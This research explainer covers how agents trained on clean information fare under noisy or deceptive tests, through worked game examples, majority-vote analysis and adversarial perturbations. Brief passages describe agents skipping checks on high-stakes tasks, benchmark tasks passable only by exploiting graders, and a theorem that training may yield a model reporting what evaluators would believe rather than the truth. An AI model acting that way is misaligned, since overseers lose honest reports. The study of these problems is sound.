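# Generalisation of agents trained on clean information to noisy, deceptive test conditions

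## Agents, clean information and the train-test gap

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and receives the consequences. A program that plays a video game is one example. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to files, a search tool or a customer database and lets it work through a task over many steps. Developers usually train agents on accurate information, such as exact positions from a simulator or up-to-date files. In use, the same agent may encounter a broken sensor, an old spreadsheet or a person who wants to mislead it. How well it performs in situations that differ from its training, such as these, is called generalisation.

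### Agents and their worlds

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from reward, a number that scores what it has just done. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that turns its observations into an action. At each step the policy picks an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the examples of a robot whose episode ends when it reaches its goal or falls, and a drone whose episode may end when the battery runs out. Some tasks, such as traffic control, have no natural end.

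The agent aims for a high total reward over the whole episode, called the return. Researchers often count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with a discount of 1 per cent a step, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. It has four main parts:

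- a set of states, *S*, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions, *A*;
- transition probabilities, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward function, *R*, which assigns a number to each step.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A chess position nearly satisfies this assumption, because a player who knows where the pieces are has little use for a record of how they got there.

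Few agents see the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only an observation, which may leave out much of the state or distort it. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from many different places, each calling for a different move. Text agents have the same problem. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a text game as an example, in which the agent issues the command "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but can't see the rest of the map. Such an agent needs some memory of what it has already seen, because the latest observation alone does not determine the right action.

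### Three ways to learn

An agent can learn its policy from reward alone. It begins by acting more or less at random, and a learning algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely and other actions less likely. In a small world, the algorithm can keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. In a larger one, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The trained agent acts as it does because those actions led to reward during training, so the quality of the information it had during training matters.

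Language-model agents start with a good deal of knowledge from text, and developers can then train them further by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this with the older practice of tuning models on human preferences, where each episode is a single step in which the model reads a prompt, writes one reply and receives one score. A tool-using agent acts over many steps. At each step it can write text that leaves the outside world unchanged, or issue a command, such as a search or a move, that fetches new information or changes something. The main reward typically arrives when the task is complete, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress on the way. Murphy adds that the effects of an action may be unknown in advance and that some actions are irreversible, problems that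 do not arise for a model that only answers questions.

Some agents learn without changing the model's weights. After a task, the agent writes a lesson in ordinary language, stores it, and rereads it when a similar task comes up. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version, in which a model reflected in writing on the feedback from one attempt and kept the reflection for the next. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula in which the output depends on fixed weights, the current observation and whatever the agent retrieves from its memory, and only the memory changes as the agent learns.

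A more recent experiment, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), tested such notes with models acting as a bank's assistant in 97 simulated customer conversations, each attempted four times. The agent could search about 700 policy documents in every condition. After each conversation, the learning agents also wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". When told only whether it had succeeded or failed, Mistral Large, an open-weights model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same model without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. Because these gains came on repeated attempts at the same tasks, they are better evidence that the model can remember and apply a lesson than that it can handle new situations. Agents can also apply lessons too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac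 and colleagues, 2026) found that notes from harmless chores, where a user had asked the agent to stop seeking confirmation, led it to skip checks on high-stakes tasks.

### Freezing the agent

To measure what an agent has learned, evaluators usually freeze it, so that it cannot update its policy or stored lessons during the test. This means switching off the learning algorithm if the agent learned from reward, and fixing both the notes and the weights if it keeps notes. Tablan and colleagues did this in a second experiment, where each of two models could search the notes that the other had written but could not add to them. Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than without memory, and that of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, was about 7 points higher.

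An agent tries things out while it is learning, so some of its failures are experiments. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), a study of programs that attack simulated computer networks, therefore interrupted training at intervals, froze the policy and ran separate evaluation episodes. Four of five training runs reached a win rate of 95 per cent in these episodes. On a network layout that was not used in training, the final frozen policy won 65.5 per cent of the time.

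Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "zero-shot" for tests like this, in which the agent gets no practice in the test environment and no data from it. Their reasons for the restriction are largely practical. Learning by trial and error in the real world can be too slow or too dangerous, so the agent has to perform reasonably well as soon as it is deployed, even if it will keep learning afterwards. Audits are also expensive, and every policy update may require new ones. Many deployed agents do keep learning, and testing them with a frozen policy may understate how well they would eventually do. The test still measures how they perform before they have had a chance to adjust, which they may never get if their first mistake is fatal.

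A frozen agent can still respond to what happens during a test episode, because its policy can take the whole history of the episode as input. For example, a frozen language model can open a third file if it finds that two others disagree. But the policy must already contain that response, and the agent cannot carry a new habit from one test episode to the next.

Kirk and colleagues also define the generalisation gap as the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments. Much early work could not have found such a gap, because researchers using the popular Atari games commonly tested a policy on exactly the environment it had trained on. These policies often did badly after even slight adjustments to the environment. Later benchmarks distinguish training environments from test environments. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a set of video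 games with program-generated levels, the agent trains on 200 fixed levels and then plays levels from the full range.

### Clean information and distribution shift

Clean information consists of observations, messages and feedback that are accurate and complete enough for the task. An agent that sees only the corridor ahead in a maze still has clean information if that view is accurate and, together with what the agent remembers, enough to find the way out. Partial observability and bad information are therefore different problems, although an agent may face both.

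In clean training, the agent receives only clean information. This is very common and often deliberate. In the banking experiment, the verdict after each conversation came from an exact comparison of the final database with the correct one, so the feedback was never wrong. Tablan and colleagues chose this to test whether such feedback is enough to learn from. They set aside how noisy feedback would be in a real bank, where a customer may confirm a solution that later turns out to be faulty.

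The most important comparison for clean training is matched training, in which the agent learns under the same kind and amount of bad information as it will meet in the test, whether the errors are accidental (noise) or chosen for their effect on the agent (deception). Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, built a benchmark around this comparison for agents that write down reusable skills. Some agents learned from clean tasks and others from tasks with added clutter, such as irrelevant files. The evaluators then froze the skills and tested them on tasks not used for learning. They gave skills learned from clean tasks to agents facing noisy ones, gave skills learned from noisy tasks to agents facing clean ones, and in one set of runs used the same noise in learning and testing. Combining the conditions this way lets an evaluator separate the harm that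 bad information does during learning from the harm it does when the agent later performs tasks, which a single noisy run mixes together.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it is tested on. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) write that it usually lowers a reinforcement learning agent's average return. They compare their method to a car crash test, because the experimenter takes a trained agent, introduces the shift at a known moment and records any loss of performance.

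In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) noted that a speech recogniser trained on clean speech will do very badly on noisy speech, and will often be highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of them had seen this in systems they trained. Such confidence makes the failure worse, because the system gives no sign of doubt that would prompt a person to take over. They wanted a system facing a new distribution to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly. They also pointed out that an agent, unlike a speech recogniser, can act to improve its information, for instance by moving closer to the person speaking. Reinforcement-learning methods of the time did little of this, which they thought might be because the usual test environments were too simple to require it.

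Distribution shift covers more than bad information. The attacking agents above faced a new network layout, which is a change in the world itself. When only the quality of information changes, the states, the effects of actions and the rewards can all stay the same, while the relationship between the world and the agent's observations shifts. The plan that earned the most reward in training may still be available and earn the same reward, but the agent can no longer reliably tell from its observations which action that plan requires.

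### A walk past ten forks

An invented game makes the problem concrete. An agent walks along a path with ten forks. Each fork has two branches, and a signpost names one of them. The right branch earns 10 points and leads on. The wrong branch ends the walk, though the agent keeps the points it has collected so far. At every fork the agent has three options:

- follow the sign;
- pay 2 points to inspect the fork, which always reveals the right branch, and then take it;
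- stop, alive, with its points.

In training the signs are always right.

In the decision process, the state includes which branch is right, but the agent sees only the sign unless it inspects. During training the sign always reveals the right branch, so seeing the sign is as good as seeing the full state. In a test with some false signs, the sign no longer reliably reveals the right branch, while the forks, the points and the three options remain the same.

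Studies of decisions under uncertainty have long used problems in which an agent can pay to look before acting. In the version of the "tiger problem" in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012), an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can pay 1 unit to listen before opening either. Listening gives only an unreliable clue, whereas inspection in the ten-fork game is never wrong, so an agent that takes a wrong branch there could always have avoided it by inspecting first.

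Suppose an agent has learned the game with accurate signs, and an evaluator freezes it and tests it on a path where some signs are false. Does its performance carry over? How should the evaluator measure that, when an agent can finish alive with few points or collect many before a wrong turn? What does the result show about the agent, beyond how it did on that path?

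## Noise, deception and how hard a test is

A storm may have turned the false signs on the ten-fork path, or somebody may have turned them to mislead the walker. A false sign looks the same to the agent in both cases, but the cause affects which signs are false and whether that would change if the agent behaved differently.

### Noise and deception

Noise consists of errors in the agent's information that nobody chose for their effect on the agent. Deception is false or misleading information that somebody chose for its effect on the agent. "Somebody" can be a computer program that searches for the most damaging error, so deception does not require a human motive. One test is whether the source would have produced different errors for an agent that reacts differently. The storm turns the same signs whether the walker obeys signs or ignores them. A person who wants the walker to fail has no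 reason to turn signs that the walker ignores, and will look for something else to falsify.

Noise can be regular as well as random, as when a broken thermometer always reads three degrees high. Regular errors need a different remedy from random ones, because the average of a thousand readings is still three degrees too high, while a single comparison with a working thermometer exposes the fault. Some regular errors cannot be detected from the readings alone. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with an accurate camera that starts on the left with probability 0.7. If that probability drops to 0.3 and the camera becomes mirrored at the same time, the agent still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time. It can only notice the fault once it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

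A falsehood repeated by a sincere colleague is harder to classify, because whoever started it may have meant to mislead. The sensible rule is to call information deceptive if anyone in the chain chose it for its effect on the people or agents who would act on it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, created this situation with groups of three language-model agents that answered questions together. None of the agents intended to deceive, but some had read a false passage. A language model had written the passages to point to a wrong answer, and for the group discussions the researchers kept only those that two other models judged to support that answer. The information was therefore deceptive even though the agents were honest, whereas a fact that an agent had misremembered would have been noise.

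An outdated file is noise unless someone planted it for the agent to find. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists reliance on outdated memory among the ways a personal assistant can mislead its user without any attack. The same information becomes deceptive when someone presents it as current. In the 120 test stories of *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to work out where an object had ended up. In a third of the stories, one agent passed on a true but old report of the object's location and claimed to have received it after the last move.

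A planted decoy, such as a file called "final version" that someone leaves for the agent to find, is deception even if every figure in it was once correct. By the definition above, some tests that evaluators describe as noisy also involve deception. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took their categories of error from records of real use, including ambiguous requests, failed tools and truncated replies. They then tuned the instructions of the model that generates the errors until the errors did as much damage as possible to a strong reference model, which makes them deception of that model. The other models in the test face errors chosen to defeat the reference model, because the researchers expected such errors to trouble them too. The resulting scores probably overstate how much ordinary errors in the same categories would reduce performance.

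### Deceptive agents and deceptive games

Much of the literature on AI deception is about systems that mislead people, whereas here the agent is the one being misled. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes misleading output that is a side effect of training from misleading output that a model selects to advance an objective. This is similar to the distinction between noise and deception, but applied to the sender. *AI Deception* (2025) likewise excludes fabrications that arise from distribution shift or gaps in a model's information. An agent that repeats a false figure from a planted file has therefore been deceived but is not itself deceiving anyone. The subjects overlap when one AI agent lies to another, so an evaluator then has to specify which agent is being tested.

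The word also has a third use. In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) call a game deceptive when its reward structure leads a learner away from the best policy, and they explicitly exclude lying and false information. In one of their games, flowers grow from seeds worth nothing to blooms worth ten points. The agent learned a circuit through the flowers and sped up until they no longer had time to grow, and the agent's score fell. Everything the agent saw was accurate. It failed because of the order in which rewards arrived during learning, so a failure in such a game is no evidence about how the agent would handle a false sign.

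### What a majority vote can absorb

One reason to separate noise from deception is that a common defence, following the majority of several sources, works against noise but can fail completely against deception. Suppose each source is right about which branch to take 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An agent that asks three sources and follows the majority succeeds when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4 per cent. With five sources the figure is 83.7 per cent, and it approaches 100 as the number of sources grows.

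If a liar who always names the wrong branch replaces one of the three sources, the majority is right only when both honest sources are right. This happens 49 per cent of the time, less often than a single honest source is right alone. A liar who controls two of the three sources decides the majority every time, however accurate the third is.

Voting relies on sources being independent, though, and even honest sources may not be. Three colleagues who copied the same outdated file are right or wrong together, so their majority is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them. The misinformed agents in the experiment by Becker and colleagues had all read the same passage. In a group of three, a majority vote could overrule one such agent but not two.

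Shared noise can therefore damage a vote as badly as a lie does, but a liar can also respond to the defence. If the agent starts to consult five sources instead of three, the liar has a motive to capture a third source, whereas the change doesn't cause the outdated file to spread to more of them. A good result against a liar may last only until the liar learns how the agent checks, while one against noise should hold for as long as the source keeps erring in the same way.

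### One error rate, five outcomes

Evaluators often describe a noisy test by its error rate. But in the ten-fork game, even with the error rate fixed at one false sign in ten, the results of an agent that always follows the sign depend on how the false signs are arranged.

| Arrangement of false signs | Survival | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Each sign is false with probability 0.1, independently | 34.9% | 58.6 |
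| One false sign per path, at a random fork | 0% | 45 |
| One lie, at the last fork | 0% | 90 |
| One lie, at the first fork | 0% | 0 |
| All ten signs false on one path in ten, all true on the others | 90% | 90 |

With independent errors, the agent gets past each fork with probability 0.9 and past all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent. It collects 10 points at each fork it passes, so its average score is 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) = 58.6 points. It survives only because chance leaves some paths with no false sign and puts two or more on others, where the extra ones do no further harm. If each path has exactly one false sign, the agent never survives. If the errors all fall on the same few paths, as they might with a faulty batch of signs, it survives nine times out of ten.

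A liar can end the walk with one false sign at any fork, and can leave the agent with no points by placing it at the first. A lie at the last fork and a faulty batch on one path in ten both leave the agent with an average of 90 points, but the agent never finishes the walk in the first case and finishes it 90 per cent of the time in the second. An error rate alone does not describe a test, so an evaluator also has to report whether the errors occur together, where they occur, and whether anyone chose them.

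### Where a shift can enter

False signs are only one way in which a test can differ from training. Wibowo and colleagues break a single step of the agent's interaction with the world into a product of probabilities:

*p*(*s*, *o*, *a*, *s*′, *r*) = *p*(*s*) × *p*(*o* | *s*) × *p*(*a* | *s*, *o*) × *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *p*(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state, *o* the observation, *a* the action, *s*′ the next state and *r* the reward. A distribution shift is a change in whatever generates at least one of these factors:

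- the starting state, for instance when episodes begin in a different part of a maze;
- the observations, as with a false sign or a shifted camera;
- the way the hardware or software carries out the policy, for instance with rounded numbers;
- the transitions, so that the same action has a different effect;
- the rewards.

Other agents are not a separate factor, because they affect an agent through its observations, as when a colleague lies, or through the transitions, as when a rival blocks the way. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks with adjustable disturbances, includes a task with such a rival, a second robot arm that gets in the way of the first.

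The same amount of noise can do very different damage depending on where it enters. Gu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot without noise, using PPO, a standard algorithm. It earned a return of 5,751 in a clean test. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations reduced the return by 84 per cent, to 901. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to its actions reduced the return by 34 per cent, to 3,790. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, equal standard deviations in observations and actions are not necessarily equally strong disturbances, so the comparison does not prove that observations matter more in general. Reward noise can only have an effect during training, because a frozen agent no longer learns from reward.

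In a more controlled comparison, Wibowo and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid and changed one factor after 250 episodes. They either shifted the agent's view of its surroundings by one cell along both axes or made the obstacles start moving. They tested PPO and two other standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, and the ranking of the three reversed between these conditions. In the 150 episodes after the view shifted, PPO succeeded 76 per cent of the time, A2C 56 per cent and DQN 44 per cent. After the obstacles began to move, DQN succeeded 80 per cent of the time, A2C 59 per cent and PPO 46 per cent.

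These figures are less clear-cut than they look because the agents went on learning after the change, so each figure combines the initial damage with the recovery. PPO also had the lowest success rate before the change, at 73 per cent against 96 for DQN, and was still improving. Each average covers only five training runs, and several of the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the reversal is a good reason to say which shift is meant when calling a method robust to distribution shift. Bad information is mostly a change in the observations, and none of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected to illustrate their taxonomy had tested such a change.

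### The average case and the worst case

Noise and deception also lead to different mathematics. Let *G*(*s*, *o*) be the return an agent can expect if the true state is *s*, it observes *o*, acts on that, and carries on from wherever it ends up. With noise, the observation comes from a fixed distribution, and the value of being in state *s* is an average over what the agent might see:

*V*(*s*) = Σ*ₒ* *p*(*o* | *s*) × *G*(*s*, *o*)

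The corresponding formula for deception comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary replaces each true observation with one from a permitted set, *B*(*s*), and picks whichever leads to the lowest return:

*V*(*s*) = min *G*(*s*, *o*), over all *o* in *B*(*s*)

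The adversary changes only what the agent sees, while the world continues to develop from the true state. The limit *B*(*s*) is needed because an adversary that could show the agent anything would make the problem trivial. In the experiments, the adversary could change each number in the observation by at most a fixed amount.

A partially observable Markov decision process does not cover this case, although it also has inaccurate observations, because its observation probabilities are part of the world and do not change with the agent's policy. The adversary's choice does depend on the policy, so an agent with a different policy would receive different false observations. This is the mathematical form of the informal check for deception.

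In the ten-fork game, let *B*(*s*) contain both possible signs at every fork. The adversary immediately lies to an agent that always follows the sign, and that agent scores 0. An agent that always inspects does the same thing whatever the sign, so it scores 80 in both the average and the worst case. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best policy for accurate observations earns nothing under the adversary, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores its observations. They also prove that under such an adversary there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one.

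Another of their theorems limits the loss to a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause. An agent whose behaviour hardly changes across *B*(*s*) therefore loses little. In practice the guarantee is weak because the constant is so large. If later rewards count for 1 per cent less at each step, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no total return can exceed 100 times that reward. The bound is then uninformative unless the action probabilities change by less than about one percentage point.

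In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot trained with PPO scored an average of 3,168 with accurate observations. It scored 2,915 with random errors inside the permitted limit, 8 per cent less, and 734 with the most damaging errors the researchers could find inside the same limit, 77 per cent less. For a two-legged walker, the three figures were 4,620, 4,480 and 914. The search for damaging errors had access to the trained policy, but any search can miss the worst error, so the true worst-case score may be even lower.

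An average suits an evaluator who has good records of how often a sensor or database errs. The worst case is better when an opponent can study the agent or when a single failure is intolerable. Most real liars know something about the agent but not everything, so their effect should lie between the average and the worst case. The term "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to a worst case over transitions, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes as a different problem from a worst case over observations. When the transitions are uncertain, the agent sees the true state, and the uncertainty is about what its actions will do.

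### What makes a test harsher

A test is harsh if its information is much worse than anything the agent met in training but the task is still solvable. Information can be worse in several ways that do not reduce to a single scale: its errors can be larger, more frequent, better targeted by someone trying to deceive the agent, or less familiar to the agent.

Larger errors usually do more damage, but not in proportion. When Gu and colleagues raised the observation noise for the running robot from 0.10 to 0.15, the performance loss rose from 84 to 89 per cent. A test at 0.15 alone would not have shown that most of the loss had already occurred at 0.10.

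Error rates in language-model agents follow a similar pattern as false material becomes more frequent. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), the rate at which false material misled five agents rose from 40.2 to 55.8 per cent as the contaminated share of their sources rose from 10 to 30 per cent, but reached only 57.9 per cent when half the sources were contaminated. False material written in a neutral news-agency tone misled the agents 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for material presented as rumour, so tests with the same share of contaminated sources can differ in how hard they are.

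How errors are targeted can matter more than their size or frequency. Gu and colleagues told a language model about a simulated robot's task and let it choose the errors in the robot's observations, within a fixed range. These errors did more harm than random ones from the same range, and still more when they came every 100 steps instead of every 500. In the ten-fork game, the agent that always follows the signs would still average 22.7 points if each sign were false with probability 0.3, three times the earlier rate, but a single deliberately false sign at the first fork leaves it with none.

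Unfamiliar kinds of error are the hardest to grade, because an agent may cope well with a severe change of one kind and badly with another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for PIE-G, a method for training agents that see through a camera, on tasks with a simulated robotic hand. PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its training performance under the hardest colour changes and about 81 per cent under the hardest changes of camera position. SGQN, a rival method, lost about 64 per cent under the colour changes and 43 per cent under the camera changes. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to read the training scores off published graphs. An agent trained on clean information has never met a false sign, so the first one it meets is an unfamiliar kind of error, even if the error rate is low.

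### Keeping the task solvable

Worse information makes a test more demanding only while the agent still has a way to succeed. Suppose the evaluator removes the option to inspect and makes each sign right exactly half the time. An agent that keeps walking then has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the end, however well it reasons, so the evaluator learns nothing about the agent from the result. With inspection available, an agent that inspects everywhere survives with 80 points even if every sign is false, so a low score reflects what the agent did. However, the agent that inspects everywhere loses 20 points because the information is bad, so an evaluator should not count the whole gap between its 80 points and the 100 available on a clean path as a failing.

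*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) requires success at a task to be equivalent to having the ability under test. Wang and colleagues apply this requirement to bad information by accepting only errors that leave the original task solvable. The agent must also be able to reach the solution. If the correct figure exists only in a folder that the agent cannot open, the agent cannot solve the task, even though the evaluator can.

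Unsolvable tasks are common enough to distort results, even where nobody has added false information. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 computer tasks that no agent had solved honestly. Only 78 passed all the researchers' checks, which included having a working reference solution by the task's author. In 14 tasks the reference solution itself failed, in 8, technical faults accounted for at least half of the failures, and 4 could be passed only by exploiting the program that graded them. There was not enough evidence to classify the remaining 21. A score of zero could therefore mean different things: agents failed all 33 attempts at one task that had a working solution, while all 18 attempts at another broke down for technical reasons before the agent had done any real work. Even the 78 tasks that passed are not certain to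 be sound, since 53 of them were backed by only one successful run of the reference solution.

Deception creates an extra difficulty, because a liar who replaces a true report with a false one also removes evidence. Yan and colleagues separated the effect of the lie from that of the lost evidence in a further experiment with GPT-5.5. In one condition, the witness who would otherwise have lied gave no information and left. A majority of the other four agents still found the object's true location in 93 of 120 stories (77.5 per cent). In another condition, the witness told the lie and then left, and the figure fell by 47 percentage points. The witness's true report was missing in both conditions, so the lie must explain the fall. The comparison shows that the four agents usually had enough true evidence between them, but not that a perfect reasoner could always have worked out which of two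 contradictory witnesses was lying.

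## Why accurate information can fail to teach checking

A solvable test leaves the agent a way to succeed, and on the ten-fork path that way is to inspect. There is a simple argument that an agent trained with accurate signs may never learn to do so. It has four premises:

1. As long as a source is accurate, following it and tracking the truth produce the same behaviour.
2. Reward depends only on behaviour, so it cannot tell an agent that follows the source from one that tracks the truth.
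3. Checking costs something, so an agent that checks an accurate source earns less than one that doesn't.
4. In the harsh test the source is sometimes false, and following it no longer leads to the same actions as tracking the truth.

An agent may finish training on clean information with a perfect score and every skill that a noisy, deceptive test requires, and still fail that test.

### The price of an inspection

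Two walkers are trained on a path where every sign is true. One follows the signs unconditionally. The other also follows them, but would inspect a fork if it saw a reason for doubt, such as a signpost that had recently been turned. No such reason appears in training, so both take the same ten branches and collect 100 points. A walker that inspects every fork collects only 80, so a learning algorithm that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely will gradually remove the habit of inspecting every fork.

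How unreliable would the signs have to be before the habit paid? If each sign is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the earlier sum for the average score of a walker that always follows becomes

10 × (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰) = 10 × *p*(1 − *p*¹⁰) / (1 − *p*)

Multiplying the sum by *p* and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except *p* and *p*¹¹, which gives the short form. When the signs are right 90 per cent of the time, following them earns 58.6 points, while inspecting everywhere still earns 80. The two habits earn the same when the sum in brackets equals 8, at *p* ≈ 0.959. An error rate of about 4 per cent cancels the whole advantage of trusting the signs, because the walker loses every point beyond a single false sign.

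Mixing the two habits works better than either alone. An inspection always deducts 2 points, but it is worth more early in the walk, when more forks lie ahead. The rule with the highest average score, found by working backwards from the last fork, is to inspect while the chance that all the remaining signs are true is below 80 per cent, and to follow the signs after that.

| Signs right | Always follow | Always inspect | Best plan | Score of best plan |
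|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 80 | follow all ten | 100 |
| 99% | 94.7 | 80 | follow all ten | 94.7 |
| 97% | 84.9 | 80 | inspect three, then follow | 86.1 |
| 95.9% | 80.0 | 80 | inspect five, then follow | 84.2 |
| 90% | 58.6 | 80 | inspect eight, then follow | 81.1 |

The first inspection becomes worthwhile only when *p*¹⁰ drops below 0.8, which happens when fewer than about 97.8 per cent of signs are right. Never checking is therefore still the best policy when one sign in a hundred is false, so training doesn't have to be perfectly clean to teach an agent never to check.

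Agents do learn to gather less information in this way. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, let agents choose between measuring the state, which carried a reward penalty, and relying on an estimate that they were learning at the same time. Over training, the agents shifted from measurements to the estimate, which increased their reward. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) likewise found that when measuring carried a penalty, agents learned to measure only when the task required it. This behaviour is sensible as long as the conditions that made measurement unnecessary continue to hold.

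Distrust alone doesn't make checking worthwhile either. A walker that was certain every sign was false would take the other branch at each fork without inspecting anything. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effect in agents that plan for the worst case. When such an agent is very unsure how the world works, the worst case it plans for can be a single definite outcome. Measuring then seems to offer no new information, so the agent measures less often than it would if it were less unsure. The paper's remedy is to let the agent keep its cautious actions but decide when to measure with a less pessimistic model. Checking is worthwhile when the agent believes a sign could be either true or false, and an agent that has only met true signs has little reason to believe this.

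### Equal in training, different in the test

The problem can arise even when the source stays accurate. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which always shows the right place. The robot learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so using the map is better than peeking in all of them. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, peeking would work better.

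In another experiment, an agent had to guess what a picture of clothing showed, losing a point for each wrong guess and trying again until it was right. On new pictures, the trained agent either answered correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. The researchers compared it with two modified versions, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that tried the remaining answers in order of likelihood. All three performed equally well in training, but the modified versions did better on new pictures. The trained agent had hardly ever needed a second guess in training, so its reward had barely depended on what it did after a wrong guess.

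For language models, the closest evidence comes from Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. Their models judged claims from pieces of evidence, each labelled as coming from a high-trust or low-trust source. The reward depended on the verdict, the format and the evidence cited, not on the labels. But in the training data, the correct verdict for every claim with a low-trust source was "refuted", so the models could use the label instead of reading the evidence. Swapping the high and low labels without changing the evidence altered 10.5 per cent of the larger model's confident verdicts before training and 15.0 per cent afterwards, although training hardly changed its accuracy.

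The larger model's increase came from switches to or from "not enough information", while outright reversals became rarer. This is less worrying if untrustworthy sources should make a model abstain. A smaller model showed no consistent change. Su and colleagues also trained on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped, so that following the labels was rewarded less than reading the evidence. This reduced the effect in the smaller model in four of six settings but made no detectable difference in the larger one.

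### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the claim that training cannot separate two such habits in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They ask how developers could train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things the developers can't observe. They define an agent as a map from distribution shifts to policies, so for any change in the world, it outputs a way of acting. An agent is "robustly capable" if that policy is optimal under every shift.

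One example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. After training, the agent learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the real weather, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and instead estimates the wind from how windy it usually is or from the other instruments' readings.

A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training. Then the method may output an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. To prove this, consider an agent that pursues the wrong goal optimally in every situation. Because of the ambiguity,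 this agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so the method may output it.

The main theorem applies this to feedback. Suppose an evaluator grades the agent's answers and makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Saying what is true and saying what the evaluator would believe then earn the same reward in training. A training method that doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another may therefore produce one that says what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent will say what the evaluator would believe. This stronger result holds for almost all environments with a single decision, if no single policy is optimal whatever the world is like and the answer affects only the reward. The weaker result doesn't need these conditions. Both results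 assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

The theorem concerns an evaluator's feedback, not the sources an agent consults, but the lemma behind it is general enough to cover the ten forks. When the signs are accurate, "take the right branch" and "take the branch on the sign" have the same best policy. This result is limited, though, because a robustly capable agent is defined as receiving the shift as an input, just as the weather agent learns about the jammed gauge. If such a walker follows a false sign, it knows the sign is false and follows it because following signs has become its goal. In an ordinary harsh test, nobody tells the agent that anything has changed, so a walker with the right goal can also fail because it suspects nothing.

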